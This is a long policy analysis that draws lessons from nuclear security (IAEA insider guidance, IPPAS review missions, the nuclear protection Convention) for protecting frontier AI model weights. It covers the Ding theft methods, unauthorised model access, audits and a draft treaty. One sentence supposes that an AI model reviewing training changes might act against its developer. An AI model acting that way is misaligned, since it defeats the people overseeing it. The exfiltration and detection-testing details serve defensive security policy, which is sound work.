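Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented insider theft at an AI company. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The theft did not involve model weights, and Ding was not a sophisticated thief. During the same period, he was discussing a senior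 job with one Chinese company and founding another.

Prosecutors alleged in the 2024 indictment that Ding had pasted text from Google's files into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. They also alleged that a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China. If so, Google's entry record showed the wrong location for him. A few thousand pages would not have exceeded a cap on outgoing data designed for terabytes of weights.

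In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge left the trade-secret convictions in place but threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison, two years' supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

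The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That is worrying for developers, because even a disorganised thief kept uploading for about 11 months. A careful thief with help from an intelligence agency would presumably do better. Ding's short sentence may also weaken the deterrent that the IAEA hopes prosecution will provide.

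In the second case, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group from an online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had reportedly guessed the model's online address from the pattern of earlier ones. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond them. The IAEA's guidance treats contractors with authorised access as possible insiders, and this incident is a good reason for AI developers to do the same.

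Nobody reported that the group had obtained the weights. The group could have asked the model for help with an attack, or saved answers for distillation, but only until Anthropic cut off its access. A regime should require developers to report unauthorised use and theft of weights as separate kinds of incident, because a government that hears only of "unauthorised access" can't tell whether the developer still controls the model.

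### Vetting a workforce with many foreign nationals

Anthropic's main security standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, which suggests that the company can't yet rely on vetting and monitoring to stop them. Governments vet people more thoroughly, using police and intelligence files, but their security clearances usually require citizenship. The American think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China, slightly more than had American first degrees. A developer that excluded foreign nationals would therefore lose much of its best staff, some of whom would go to work for foreign rivals.

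Nationality is a poor test of loyalty, although foreign staff can face particular pressure, for example if a government threatens relatives at home. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the CIA and the FBI, were American citizens with security clearances. Smirnov was a Russian with a long record of honest work at a Russian institute.

Even a fair check will mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose two of a developer's 2,000 employees are spies, and a check flags half of all spies and 5 per cent of honest staff. It will flag one of the two spies and about 100 honest people. Treating everyone it flags as a suspect would be unjust and would discourage colleagues from reporting concerns. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after several cases against academics collapsed and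 critics accused it of bias.

Developers can reduce these drawbacks by vetting people according to their access. Most researchers can work through tools that run experiments on a model without letting them copy its weights. Only the much smaller group who can copy the weights, change the logs or approve exports would need a government check, whatever their nationality. A developer might still have to move some foreign researchers to other work, but it wouldn't need to dismiss them. This wouldn't protect algorithmic insights, which researchers have to know to do their jobs.

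### Keeping people who can report wrongdoing

Restricting access also leaves fewer people who could notice a crime by someone who still has access. The IAEA warns that an insider can hold any position, including the highest. If five people control a model's weights and training, a chief executive who wants to put a hidden behaviour in the model needs to persuade or replace only those five. Compartmentalising the work makes this easier, because each engineer sees too little to understand the whole change.

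AI developers should probably separate the ability to inspect a model from the ability to copy it. A wider group of employees could read the record of training changes, see who approved each one and question the model, without being able to export the weights. Two people from different teams could approve each change. An AI model could do some of the checking, but it might itself act against its developer, so its approval shouldn't replace a person's.

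People also have to feel safe reporting what they find. The IAEA tells managers to encourage people to report suspicious behaviour without fear of punishment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company fired him in 2024 partly because he had warned its board about weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that his warning was the reason. Whoever is right, a dispute like this can discourage other employees from speaking up.

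California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection applies to staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a suspicious change to the weights may not qualify. Extending it to anyone with access to the weights or their logs would cover that engineer. These employees would also need an official outside the company who is cleared to receive security secrets, so they could report their own managers without publishing details that would help a thief.

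## Inviting foreign experts to review the protection

The imagined fuel plant now has a threat statement, barriers, guards and measures against insiders, but a foreign government has only the host country's word that they work. No international inspectorate checks them. The closest equivalent is IPPAS, a service through which the IAEA sends foreign experts to countries that request a review. These experts see far more than other outsiders do, but they report to the country they reviewed. AI has no such service, though two proposals published in 2026 include many of its elements.

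### From the request to the follow-up

The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) describe the procedure, which starts with a letter from the government to the IAEA. The government chooses from five modules, which cover national laws and authorities, nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive material such as hospital sources, and computer security. The fuel plant's government would probably choose the first two, and it could leave out computer security if it knew its computers were badly protected. The IAEA is also developing a sixth module, on material accounting, according to its *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025).

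The IAEA appoints a staff member to organise the mission and, with the host's consent, an experienced foreign expert to lead it. Three or four months before the mission, they meet officials in the host country to agree which sites the team will visit, whom it will interview and how it will handle secrets. The IAEA proposes the other experts and sends the host a summary of their careers, and the host can reject any of them. At least a month before the team arrives, the host should supply, in English, its laws, regulations and a description of its authorities.

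A mission usually lasts ten working days. The experts read documents, interview officials and plant staff, then watch people work. If the fuel plant's rules require two people in the strongroom, an expert could ask a technician what happens when a partner is ill, and later watch whether anyone enters alone. The guidelines describe the interviews as possibly the most important part of the mission and advise experts not to turn them into interrogations. The experts compare findings every day and critique each other's written notes.

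In its report, the team sorts its advice by how firmly international rules support it. A recommendation rests on the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, its 2005 Amendment or the IAEA's top-level guidance. If the plant let unvetted contractors into the strongroom, the team would recommend vetting them. A suggestion has a weaker basis, such as detailed IAEA guides or common practice abroad. For example, the team might suggest changing the pairs of technicians more often. The team also records good practices that other countries could copy.

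The team leader gives the host a draft report at a final meeting, and the host has four weeks to comment. The IAEA keeps one copy of the final report, gives the other to the host, and shows it to nobody else without the host's permission. The agency recommends a follow-up mission within three to five years to check how the host has acted on the advice, but the host has to request that mission too.

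According to the guidelines, a team may not have the time, or access to the necessary secrets, to judge whether a site's protection would work. These secrets include the design basis threat, how long the barriers would delay attackers, and how long the guards would take to respond. Without this information, experts can check that the site's staff compare the two times and test the sensors, but they can't say whether the guards would stop an attack.

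### Thirty years of missions

The IAEA set up the service in 1995 and sent the first missions to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996. It completed the hundredth, in Zambia, in 2023. By then 60 countries had hosted at least one, according to the IAEA's article *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*. Sixty of the hundred missions went to Europe, 18 to Asia and the Pacific, 11 to Africa, nine to Latin America and the Caribbean, and two to North America.

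In May 2025 the IAEA said that "more than 60" countries had hosted missions. The IAEA and the trade press have reported later missions, which bring the total to at least 109 missions by the end of 2025.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all hosted missions by 2016, and China hosted one in 2017. Russia and India appear never to have hosted one, although Russian experts have served on teams abroad. The US Department of Energy and its nuclear weapons agency hosted another mission in early 2024, and the team visited a reactor facility at Sandia National Laboratories (IAEA, 2024). Sandia also designs parts of nuclear weapons, so the visit shows that a state can let foreigners into one building at a very sensitive site without opening the rest.

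### Russians and Americans at Rooppur

The mission to Bangladesh from 30 November to 11 December 2025 shows that the service can bring together experts from politically divided countries. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that a British inspector, Richard Peake, led the team of eight. The other members were one expert each from Australia, the Czech Republic, France, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States, and one IAEA staff member.

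The team visited Rooppur, northwest of Dhaka, where the Russian state company Rosatom was building two large reactors. An American helped review the plant's security while Russia was at war with Ukraine, which the United States had armed. The team, including its Russian expert, also visited an American-designed research reactor near Dhaka. The review covered national rules, facilities, transport and computer security. It took place before Rooppur's reactors entered commercial operation, and changes are usually cheaper at that stage.

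Neither Russia nor the United States had much to gain from stealing Bangladesh's nuclear material, and both had reasons to keep it away from terrorists. Bangladesh could also have rejected either expert. These conditions made cooperation easier, but not all of them would hold at an AI company.

### What outsiders learn

According to the magazine, the team found strong commitment and openness in Bangladesh. The team also noted that parts of the regulatory framework were at an early stage of implementation and that the country needed to train more people. India, which borders Bangladesh, might want to know which parts, and whether they included staff vetting or the armed response at Rooppur, but the published summary doesn't include these details.

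Switzerland's follow-up mission produced a similar summary. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the team found a strong national system and "significant progress" on the findings of a 2018 mission. Readers can't tell how many recommendations the Swiss had carried out, or whether an important one was still open. Bernard Stauffer, a Swiss official, said at an IAEA event before the visit that countries should treat a mission as a challenge to their system but "not as a grading".

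Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant (2016) report in *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* that the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada released more of their results than other hosts, publishing the findings on their national rules and regulators. They argue that this part of a review is rarely secret, whereas the details of a particular site usually are. From the published findings, foreign governments could at least see whether the law required the right protections.

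The IAEA also collects good practices in a database, which held 532 in 2023. Only officials nominated by member countries can use it, but the IAEA's brochure *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)* lists a hundred of the practices without naming the countries. One operator promptly disables the badges of staff on sick leave or long trips. Another maintains its security equipment as strictly as its safety systems, which would have helped at Y-12, where a camera had been broken for months. Operators can copy these practices, but because the countries are unnamed, a government worried about a particular neighbour can't use them to judge that neighbour's security.

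### Whether missions improve security

The IAEA says that security missions have led to "tangible improvements" worldwide, but its public accounts don't show how many of the recommendations hosts have carried out. It does publish such figures for its safety reviews of power plants.

Finland offers better evidence than most countries. It hosted missions in 2009, 2012 and 2022, and the head of its regulator, Petteri Tiippana, says in the brochure that the country was using the latest findings to rewrite its Nuclear Energy Act. That change is specific and plausibly linked to the mission, but Finland might have made many of the same changes anyway. Countries that invite three reviews are also probably more careful than those that invite none, so comparing hosts with other countries would exaggerate the missions' effect.

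Follow-up missions could provide stronger evidence, because a second team checks what happened after the first mission. But only 22 of the first hundred missions were follow-ups. Bangladesh waited 16 years between its first mission and its second, more than three times the longest interval the IAEA recommends.

Some of the benefit may come before the experts arrive. The guidelines encourage the host to assess itself first, which makes the police, the regulator and the plant's managers compare their plans. A regulator who already knows about a weakness can also use the foreign team's recommendation to support a request for money. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has published measurements of them. Missions probably help countries that want to improve, but there is little evidence of how they affect other countries.

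### The case against the service, and the case for secrecy

Invited reviews miss the countries that most need them, since a government that neglects its nuclear sites has little reason to invite reviewers. A government that does invite a team can steer it away from the worst site and then ignore its report, usually without other countries finding out. Nilsson and colleagues conclude that the system gives the public no substantive information about whether a country's nuclear security works.

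They also found the service too small. They estimated that the IAEA would need to run about 20 missions a year to visit every country with a nuclear programme every five years, and every country that has only strong radioactive sources every ten. It averaged 3.6 a year up to 2016 and about 3.8 from then until the hundredth mission. At its more recent rate of five a year, visiting each of the 56 countries with nuclear programmes once would take 11 years. Nobody certifies the experts, so a host has to judge them by their careers and reputations.

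Defenders reply that states invite missions because the results stay confidential. Tiippana describes confidential discussion with foreign specialists as a key benefit that is not available elsewhere. An official who expected newspapers to report a broken alarm would have a strong reason to keep the experts from seeing it. Publishing the reports could therefore give outsiders more information about a country but leave its own regulator with less.

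This is a good argument for secrecy about particular sites, but a weaker one for secrecy about laws and regulators, since three countries have published such results. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, takes a middle course that Nilsson and colleagues recommend studying. It audits the aviation security of all its member states and can warn the other members about a serious unresolved problem without telling the public. A nuclear version would give a worried neighbour information it could act on, but states have not agreed to one.

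IPPAS therefore helps the host more than it assures anyone else. An AI version would have the same weakness unless states changed what the experts may report.

### Two proposals for AI

No international team is publicly known to have visited an AI developer to review how it protects its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests foreign companies' models, comes closest. But its published tests mostly concern what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold, not whether someone could steal the weights.

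*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent private auditors use confidential information to examine the leading developers. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, and security against theft and tampering. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas RAND's security levels describe how strong the protection is.

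The best current practice reaches the lowest assurance level, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would require auditors to get more confidential access and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to run an audit at the third or fourth level. For now, reviewers could find carelessness but could miss a second set of servers that the company had hidden.

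The reviewers could also become a way in for thieves. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine this danger in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research body. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts. One of the paper's examples is LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved outside researchers in 2023. The model's complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

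RUSI's framework describes three levels of access. With black-box access, reviewers can only put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and documents about the security architecture. A security team would need the security documents but not the weights, just as someone checking the fuel plant's locks doesn't need to handle uranium. A security mission therefore needs its own access rules, which would allow much more access to the building and the network than RUSI's black-box level does, but only slightly more to the model.

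Hurel and colleagues also warn about stolen passwords and access that stays open after a review ends. A mission could avoid both by giving the experts no accounts. The developer's staff would operate the machines while the experts chose what to check and watched the screen.

### Who would visit

An AI mission could start as a nuclear one does, with an invitation from the developer's home government. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA to organise the mission, but the network of government AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, could run a trial. China was not among the network's founding members, though. A team of about eight would need specialists in network defence, chips, building security, staff vetting and access logs.

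Choosing the experts' nationalities would be harder than it was for Rooppur. The most capable attackers on RAND's scale are foreign intelligence services, and one of them might question an expert after the trip, whether or not the expert wanted to help. The United States would be very unlikely to admit a Chinese government specialist to Anthropic's server rooms, and China would presumably refuse to admit an American one to DeepSeek's. Experts from countries that both governments tolerate would be easier to accept, but few people there have the right skills, and each government would have to trust that the other had not recruited the experts.

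Dividing the work would reduce the number of foreigners who learn anything dangerous. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that national regulators should do most of the checking at nuclear sites, while the international team reviews the national system and visits a few sites as examples. In AI, private auditors with security clearance from the home government could examine a developer in depth. The foreign team would then read the auditors' methods, choose part of their work at random and watch them repeat it.

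Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for alternatives to developers paying their own auditors. One option would be to pay auditors from a common fund, financed by a fee on all large developers.

### What the team could inspect

The team should check results wherever it can, because a result usually reveals less sensitive information than a design. Suppose a developer lists 400 servers that are allowed to hold the weights. The experts pick 60 at random and watch staff check the software and access records on each. If 20 of the 400 were badly set up, the chance that the sample would miss all of them is about 4 per cent. The experts would not need a map of the network, only assurance that they could choose freely from the full list. This check can't find a copy of the weights on a server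 that the developer left off the list.

The team could test detection with a decoy, a worthless file as large as the weights and stored under the same protection. Testers with security clearance would try to copy it out 20 times over several months, at moments the team had chosen, without warning the security staff. If the staff caught all 20 attempts, the team could be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate was at least about 86 per cent. The experts would learn how many attempts failed and how quickly someone responded, but not which signal revealed the testers. The detection rate would apply only to the methods the testers tried, and a foreign intelligence service may have better ones.

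Reviewers can't answer some questions without seeing secrets. For example, someone has to read the network plan to know whether the weights could be anywhere other than the 400 servers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Two members could read the plan in a guarded room and tell the others only whether it matched the list. As in a nuclear mission, sensitive notes would stay with the host or be destroyed.

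The experts should not see the alarm settings, which could help a spy stay unnoticed, or the names of the employees who can copy the weights, whom a spy could try to bribe. They could still learn how many such employees there are and what share of them the government has vetted.

### What the team could tell other governments

An international review mission would give foreign governments little assurance if its report went only to the host. Brundage and colleagues propose a full report for the company's leaders and, in some cases, regulators, with a redacted one for everyone else. The mission could add a version for participating governments, as happens in aviation security.

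| Reader | What the report would contain |
|---|---|
| The developer and its home regulator | Every weakness found, and how to fix it |
| Other participating governments | The class of attacker tested, the results in each area, what the team asked to see but could not, and the number of recommendations still open |
| The public | The dates, the scope, and whether the developer met the security level it claims |

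Listing what the team could not see would answer much of the objection that hosts choose the scope. A host could still keep the experts out of a building, but other governments would know that it had. Counting open recommendations would put some pressure on the developer to act on them, even if it had no legal duty to do so.

The two shorter versions should come out on a fixed date, perhaps 90 days after every mission, whatever the result. If the organisers waited until a developer had repaired its faults, everyone would learn to take a delay as a sign of failure. A public statement that a developer had missed its level would help thieves a little, but they could already learn roughly where OpenAI and Anthropic stood from the press reports of December 2026. A mission would at least answer Anthropic's objection that the assessors had not seen its internal systems.

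The findings would also need to expire much sooner than the nuclear interval of three to five years. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. A result might lapse when the developer moves its weights to a new data centre, or when a new model defeats a test network that earlier models could not. Short repeat visits and automatic checks would have to fill the gaps between full missions, which would worsen the shortage of experts.

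Developers would accept these missions more readily if they brought in business. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. A foreign health ministry could refuse to buy from any developer that has not had a recent mission. This would give companies that sell abroad a reason to ask their governments to invite one, but it would not affect a developer that works only for its own state.

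## Binding states by treaty: the Convention on physical protection and its Amendment

A government that never invites a review mission may still have duties to other states under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. States adopted the Convention in October 1979, and it took effect in February 1987. Together with its 2005 Amendment, it is the only treaty that obliges states to protect civilian nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. It contains strict requirements for punishing thieves but vague ones for how well a state must guard its material, and it doesn't cover military stocks or the acts of armed forces. A treaty on model weights could borrow much of the nuclear text, but those clauses would work better against criminals than against foreign intelligence services.

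### A shipment under the 1979 Convention

Suppose the imagined fuel plant sells a research reactor overseas 6 kilograms of its uranium metal, enriched to 90 per cent. Its 5.4 kilograms of uranium-235 put the metal in Category I. Under the text reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026), the plant's government can't authorise the export until it has assurances that the metal will get Category I protection for the whole journey. Escorts must watch the metal constantly and keep in close contact with forces that could respond to an attack. The sender, carrier and receiver must agree in advance when, where and how responsibility passes between them. Countries along the route must also get advance notice.

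These rules put some pressure on states outside the Convention. A member can't import nuclear material from a non-member without similar assurances, and it must seek them before letting a shipment between two non-members cross its land or use its ports.

Suppose a sailor steals the container in a foreign port and flies home to a third country, and all the countries involved are members. Each must already have made the theft a serious crime, along with robbery, embezzlement and threats to hurt people with nuclear material. Both the country where the theft took place and the sailor's home country must be able to try the sailor. Any other member where the sailor turns up must either extradite him or her or put the case before its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever and without undue delay". If two countries have no extradition treaty, they can use the Convention as one. Members must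 also send each other evidence.

This means that no member can openly shelter a nuclear thief. It doesn't guarantee a conviction, because each country's prosecutors and courts still apply their own law.

Under the Convention, a country that loses nuclear material must tell other states that "appear to it to be concerned". If it asks for help, the other members must do what they can to recover the material and return it. Every member names a contact point so that the others know which office to call.

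The 1979 text's duties on crime and recovery applied to the 24 kilograms still in the plant's strongroom, but its required levels of protection did not. NTI explains that states in the negotiations regarded protection at home as a domestic matter. The treaty therefore required armed forces to be within call for 6 kilograms on a ship, but required no specific protection for 24 kilograms in a building.

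### What the Amendment added

The attacks of September 2001 weakened that position, and in July 2005 a conference of members adopted the Amendment. It extends the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. Each member must have laws and a regulator to prevent theft and sabotage, find missing material, and limit the release of radiation if sabotage succeeds.

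The *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Canada Treaty Series, 2023) lists twelve Fundamental Principles for physical protection. The first five divide responsibility among the state, its regulator and the licence-holder, as the IAEA's guidance does. They keep the state responsible during international transport until another state takes over, and they call for licences, inspections, penalties and a regulator independent of anyone who promotes nuclear energy.

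The other seven describe good protection. The state should base it on a current assessment of the threat, grade it by the possible consequences, and require several layers that an attacker has to overcome. Organisations should make security part of their culture, check the quality of their measures, rehearse emergency plans and keep sensitive details secret.

The Amendment also adds crimes, including sabotaging a nuclear facility, smuggling material across a border and organising others to commit an offence. A member can no longer refuse extradition merely because the crime was political. It can still refuse if it has good reason to think the requesting country wants to punish the person for their race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or opinions.

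If saboteurs damage a plant, its government must warn any country the radiation is likely to reach. A government that learns of a credible threat to a plant abroad "shall decide on appropriate steps" to inform the country concerned. This wording leaves an intelligence service some room to protect its sources.

The Amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016, nearly eleven years after its adoption. Two thirds of the Convention's members had to ratify it, so the target rose as countries joined only the Convention, and it ended at 102. The United States ratified in July 2015, ten years after the conference. A series of nuclear security summits helped, and The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that the number of parties more than tripled over the course of the summits.

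By July 2025 the Convention had 165 parties, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025). Of these, 138 had joined the Amendment and 27 had accepted only the 1979 text. The list of parties on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* includes 30 countries with working nuclear power plants, but not Iran, which has one at Bushehr.

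### Inspections, standards and military stocks

The Convention "does not provide for inspections", according to NTI. Each state inspects its own sites and sends the IAEA only the laws and regulations that put the treaty into effect. A foreign government could learn from these that the fuel plant's country requires two people in the strongroom, but not whether the plant's staff follow the rule. Some members are slow to send even their laws and regulations. Oman joined the Amendment in June 2022 and had not submitted its legislation by February 2025.

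A member also doesn't have to report a trial if the thief and the material both stay in the country. Leonid Smirnov and the uranium he stole from the Luch institute both stayed in Russia, so the Convention didn't oblige Russia to tell anyone how his case ended.

If two members disagree about what the treaty requires, one of them can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other has opted out. At least 17 members have opted out, including China, France, Israel, Pakistan and Russia.

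The treaty also sets few standards that a court could apply. Its specific levels of protection still cover only international transport. At home, a state has to follow the Fundamental Principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". A neighbouring state might consider one guard and a padlock inadequate for Category I metal, but no article sets a minimum number of guards. The preamble refers to the IAEA's more detailed recommendations without making them binding. This vagueness can be defended, since a treaty full of numbers would have attracted fewer members and needed amending whenever attackers changed their methods.

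Military stocks are a larger gap. The amended text excludes material "used or retained for military purposes" and any site that holds it. The treaty therefore doesn't cover Y-12, the American weapons site that three peace activists broke into in 2012. In 2015 NTI estimated that about 83 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material was in military hands. The preamble records only an understanding that states protect military material stringently. A separate United Nations convention on nuclear terrorism, also from 2005, covers some crimes involving this material but doesn't set up a system for protecting it.

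### Nuclear sites in wartime

The Amendment also excludes "the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict", which it leaves to the laws of war. It adds that this exclusion doesn't authorise attacks on civilian nuclear sites. One of those laws, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, restricts attacks on nuclear power stations but doesn't give enrichment plants the same protection, and the United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified it.

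Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine in March 2022. Russia and Ukraine have both joined the Amendment. If a gang had occupied the plant and endangered its cooling, every member state would have had to treat the gang as criminals. Because an army did it, the Convention's duties don't apply.

The Zaporizhzhia plant is still in danger. On 25 November 2026 it lost its last external power line, reportedly because of military activity, and ran its cooling on diesel generators for the 28th time since the war began. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the IAEA was trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire so engineers could repair the line. The agency has kept experts at Ukraine's nuclear plants since 2022. Their presence and the ceasefires have probably protected the plant more than the treaty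 has.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States, which have also joined the Amendment, attacked nuclear sites in Iran. A year later the IAEA (2026) told its governing board that it had not been back to the damaged sites and could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran had enriched this material to as much as 60 per cent. If all of it were at that level, it would contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Outsiders can't tell whether the uranium is still where Iran kept it, the government has moved it or someone has stolen some.

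In an IAEA statement (2026) from March, the agency's director general pointed to nonbinding resolutions by its members that armed attacks on nuclear facilities should never take place. In May 2026 a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, forcing the plant to use backup generators. The Emirates had joined the Amendment and hosted a review mission in 2016, but neither is designed to stop such an attack.

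### Thirty years between reviews

The members first reviewed the Convention in 1992, when 35 of them met in Vienna and unanimously supported it. They didn't hold another review until March 2022. The Convention requires one conference five years after it enters into force, and the Amendment requires another five years after its own entry into force. After that, members meet only if a majority asks, and no more than once every five years.

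Preparations for the 2022 conference began in 2018. Members spent much of the time debating who could attend, especially non-governmental organisations and states outside the Amendment. The conference opened less than four weeks after Russia seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and the American ambassador Bonnie Jenkins condemned Russia's conduct at Ukraine's nuclear sites there as "brazen and irresponsible". The members still agreed on a detailed final document. A majority asked the IAEA to hold another conference within six years, and the agency has scheduled it for 5 to 9 April 2027.

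Neakrase (2025), in *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference*, presents NTI's case for holding review conferences regularly. Senior officials have paid less attention to nuclear security since the summits ended in 2016, and conferences give them a reason to revisit the subject and compare experience. Neakrase wants the 2027 conference at least to request another one, and preferably to make reviews permanent, as NPT members did for their treaty in 1995. The paper also suggests that members declare the text broad enough to cover drones, cyberattacks and AI without another amendment. That seems wise, since the last amendment took eleven years to enter into force.

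The roadmap schedules a preparatory committee for the last quarter of 2026 to settle the rules and programme for April. Neakrase urged members to reuse the 2022 rules so that the committee could focus on substance and start drafting the final document. The paper warned in 2025 that without early instructions from members, the IAEA would probably hold only one preparatory meeting, mostly about procedure.

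Members have disagreed more about what a review may cover than about whether to hold one. Some want to limit the review to a narrow definition of physical protection, which could exclude subjects such as cyberattacks. Ministers at a wider IAEA conference on nuclear security in 2024 failed to agree on a declaration, so the members can't count on consensus in April.

Even a successful conference wouldn't provide much assurance. Neakrase thinks it should not be "a formal reporting or assessment exercise", and members probably wouldn't attend if it were. There is also little evidence so far that reviews bring in new members. Hiroshima for Peace notes that ratifications of the Amendment doubled in 2022, but by NTI's list they rose only from two to four.

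### A draft convention on model weights

An AI convention could follow the nuclear one clause by clause. Some clauses would need only small changes, but others would fail if drafters simply replaced "nuclear material" with "model weights".

| Clause | What members would promise | What differs from the nuclear text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | To cover weights above an agreed threshold of ability or training compute | The threshold has to move as technology improves |
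| Protection | To require developers to meet an agreed security level and to test whether they do | The nuclear treaty sets no level for domestic sites |
| Transfers | To let weights go to a foreign data centre only with assurances about their protection there | Very little |
| Crimes | To punish unauthorised copying, tampering, and bribing or threatening staff to help | "Theft" has to include copying |
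| Legal help | To prosecute or extradite suspects and to share evidence | State hackers remain out of reach |
| Contact point | To warn all members within a day of confirming a theft | The nuclear treaty sets no deadline and lets the victim choose whom to tell |
| Recovery | To find and delete copies, and to stop people from running them | Nobody can know that the last copy is gone |
| National reports | To report laws, tests and incidents every year | Nuclear members report only their laws, with no yearly deadline |

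The transfer clause may be the most useful. Developers already run models in rented data centres abroad, and many governments want more data centres on their territory. If a country had to join the convention before it could receive the weights of the best models, it would have a strong reason to join. The nuclear export rule gives member states similar leverage over countries that want to buy fuel.

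The clause on crimes needs careful wording, because in some legal systems theft means taking something away from its owner. In 2012 an American appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied trading software from Goldman Sachs. One of its reasons was that purely electronic code didn't count as stolen "goods". Congress changed the law on trade secrets later that year, but other countries may have similar gaps. The drafters should probably leave out distillation, since governments that consider it legitimate would otherwise not join.

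Excluding military material would weaken an AI treaty much more than it weakens the Convention, because an army and the public can use the same model weights at once, while a kilogram of uranium can't be in both a warhead and a civilian reactor. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If military use took a model out of the treaty, a government could exempt almost any model by buying access to it. A better clause would exempt copies on military networks from reporting but still require the state to protect them, since a thief could use a military copy as easily as a civilian one.

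The drafters of an AI treaty should also keep technical details out of the main text. The 2005 Amendment changed two annex footnotes to give radiation levels in grays as well as rads, an older unit. Because the annexes are part of the Convention, even that change did not take effect for eleven years. An AI treaty could put its thresholds and security levels in an annex that a technical committee can revise every few months by majority vote.

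### When returning the stolen copy doesn't help

Members of the nuclear Convention must return stolen material to its owner, which ends the danger from that theft. A similar duty would achieve almost nothing for stolen model weights, because the thief may have other copies.

Members could promise to make stolen weights harder to find and use by requiring websites to remove them and cloud companies to refuse to run them. After LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023, Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't stop the weights from spreading. A larger model would be somewhat easier to contain, since fewer people have the chips to run it.

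Cloud companies would also need a way to recognise the stolen file. Checking its cryptographic fingerprint wouldn't be enough, because a careful thief can change the fingerprint by altering a single weight. Comparing a sample of the weights, or the model's answers to a set of test questions, could still reveal a lightly altered copy. But this works only on computers that investigators are allowed to examine, and a thief with a private cluster of chips could avoid cloud companies altogether.

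A warning may therefore be more useful than a search. Other countries need a description of the container when uranium is missing, so that border guards can look for it, but when weights are missing they need to know what the model can do. If it is unusually good at finding flaws in a certain kind of software, the owners of that software can start repairing it at once. A developer may want to keep the loss quiet to avoid alarming investors, so the treaty should require the developer's government to send the warning whether or not the developer agrees. Members would have to keep the details secret, as the nuclear Convention already requires for confidential information.

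### When the thief is a member

The nuclear Convention does not ban its members from stealing from one another. The negotiators had little need for such a ban, because governments rarely steal nuclear material from other countries. It would be the most important commitment in an AI treaty, because foreign intelligence services are the most capable thieves.

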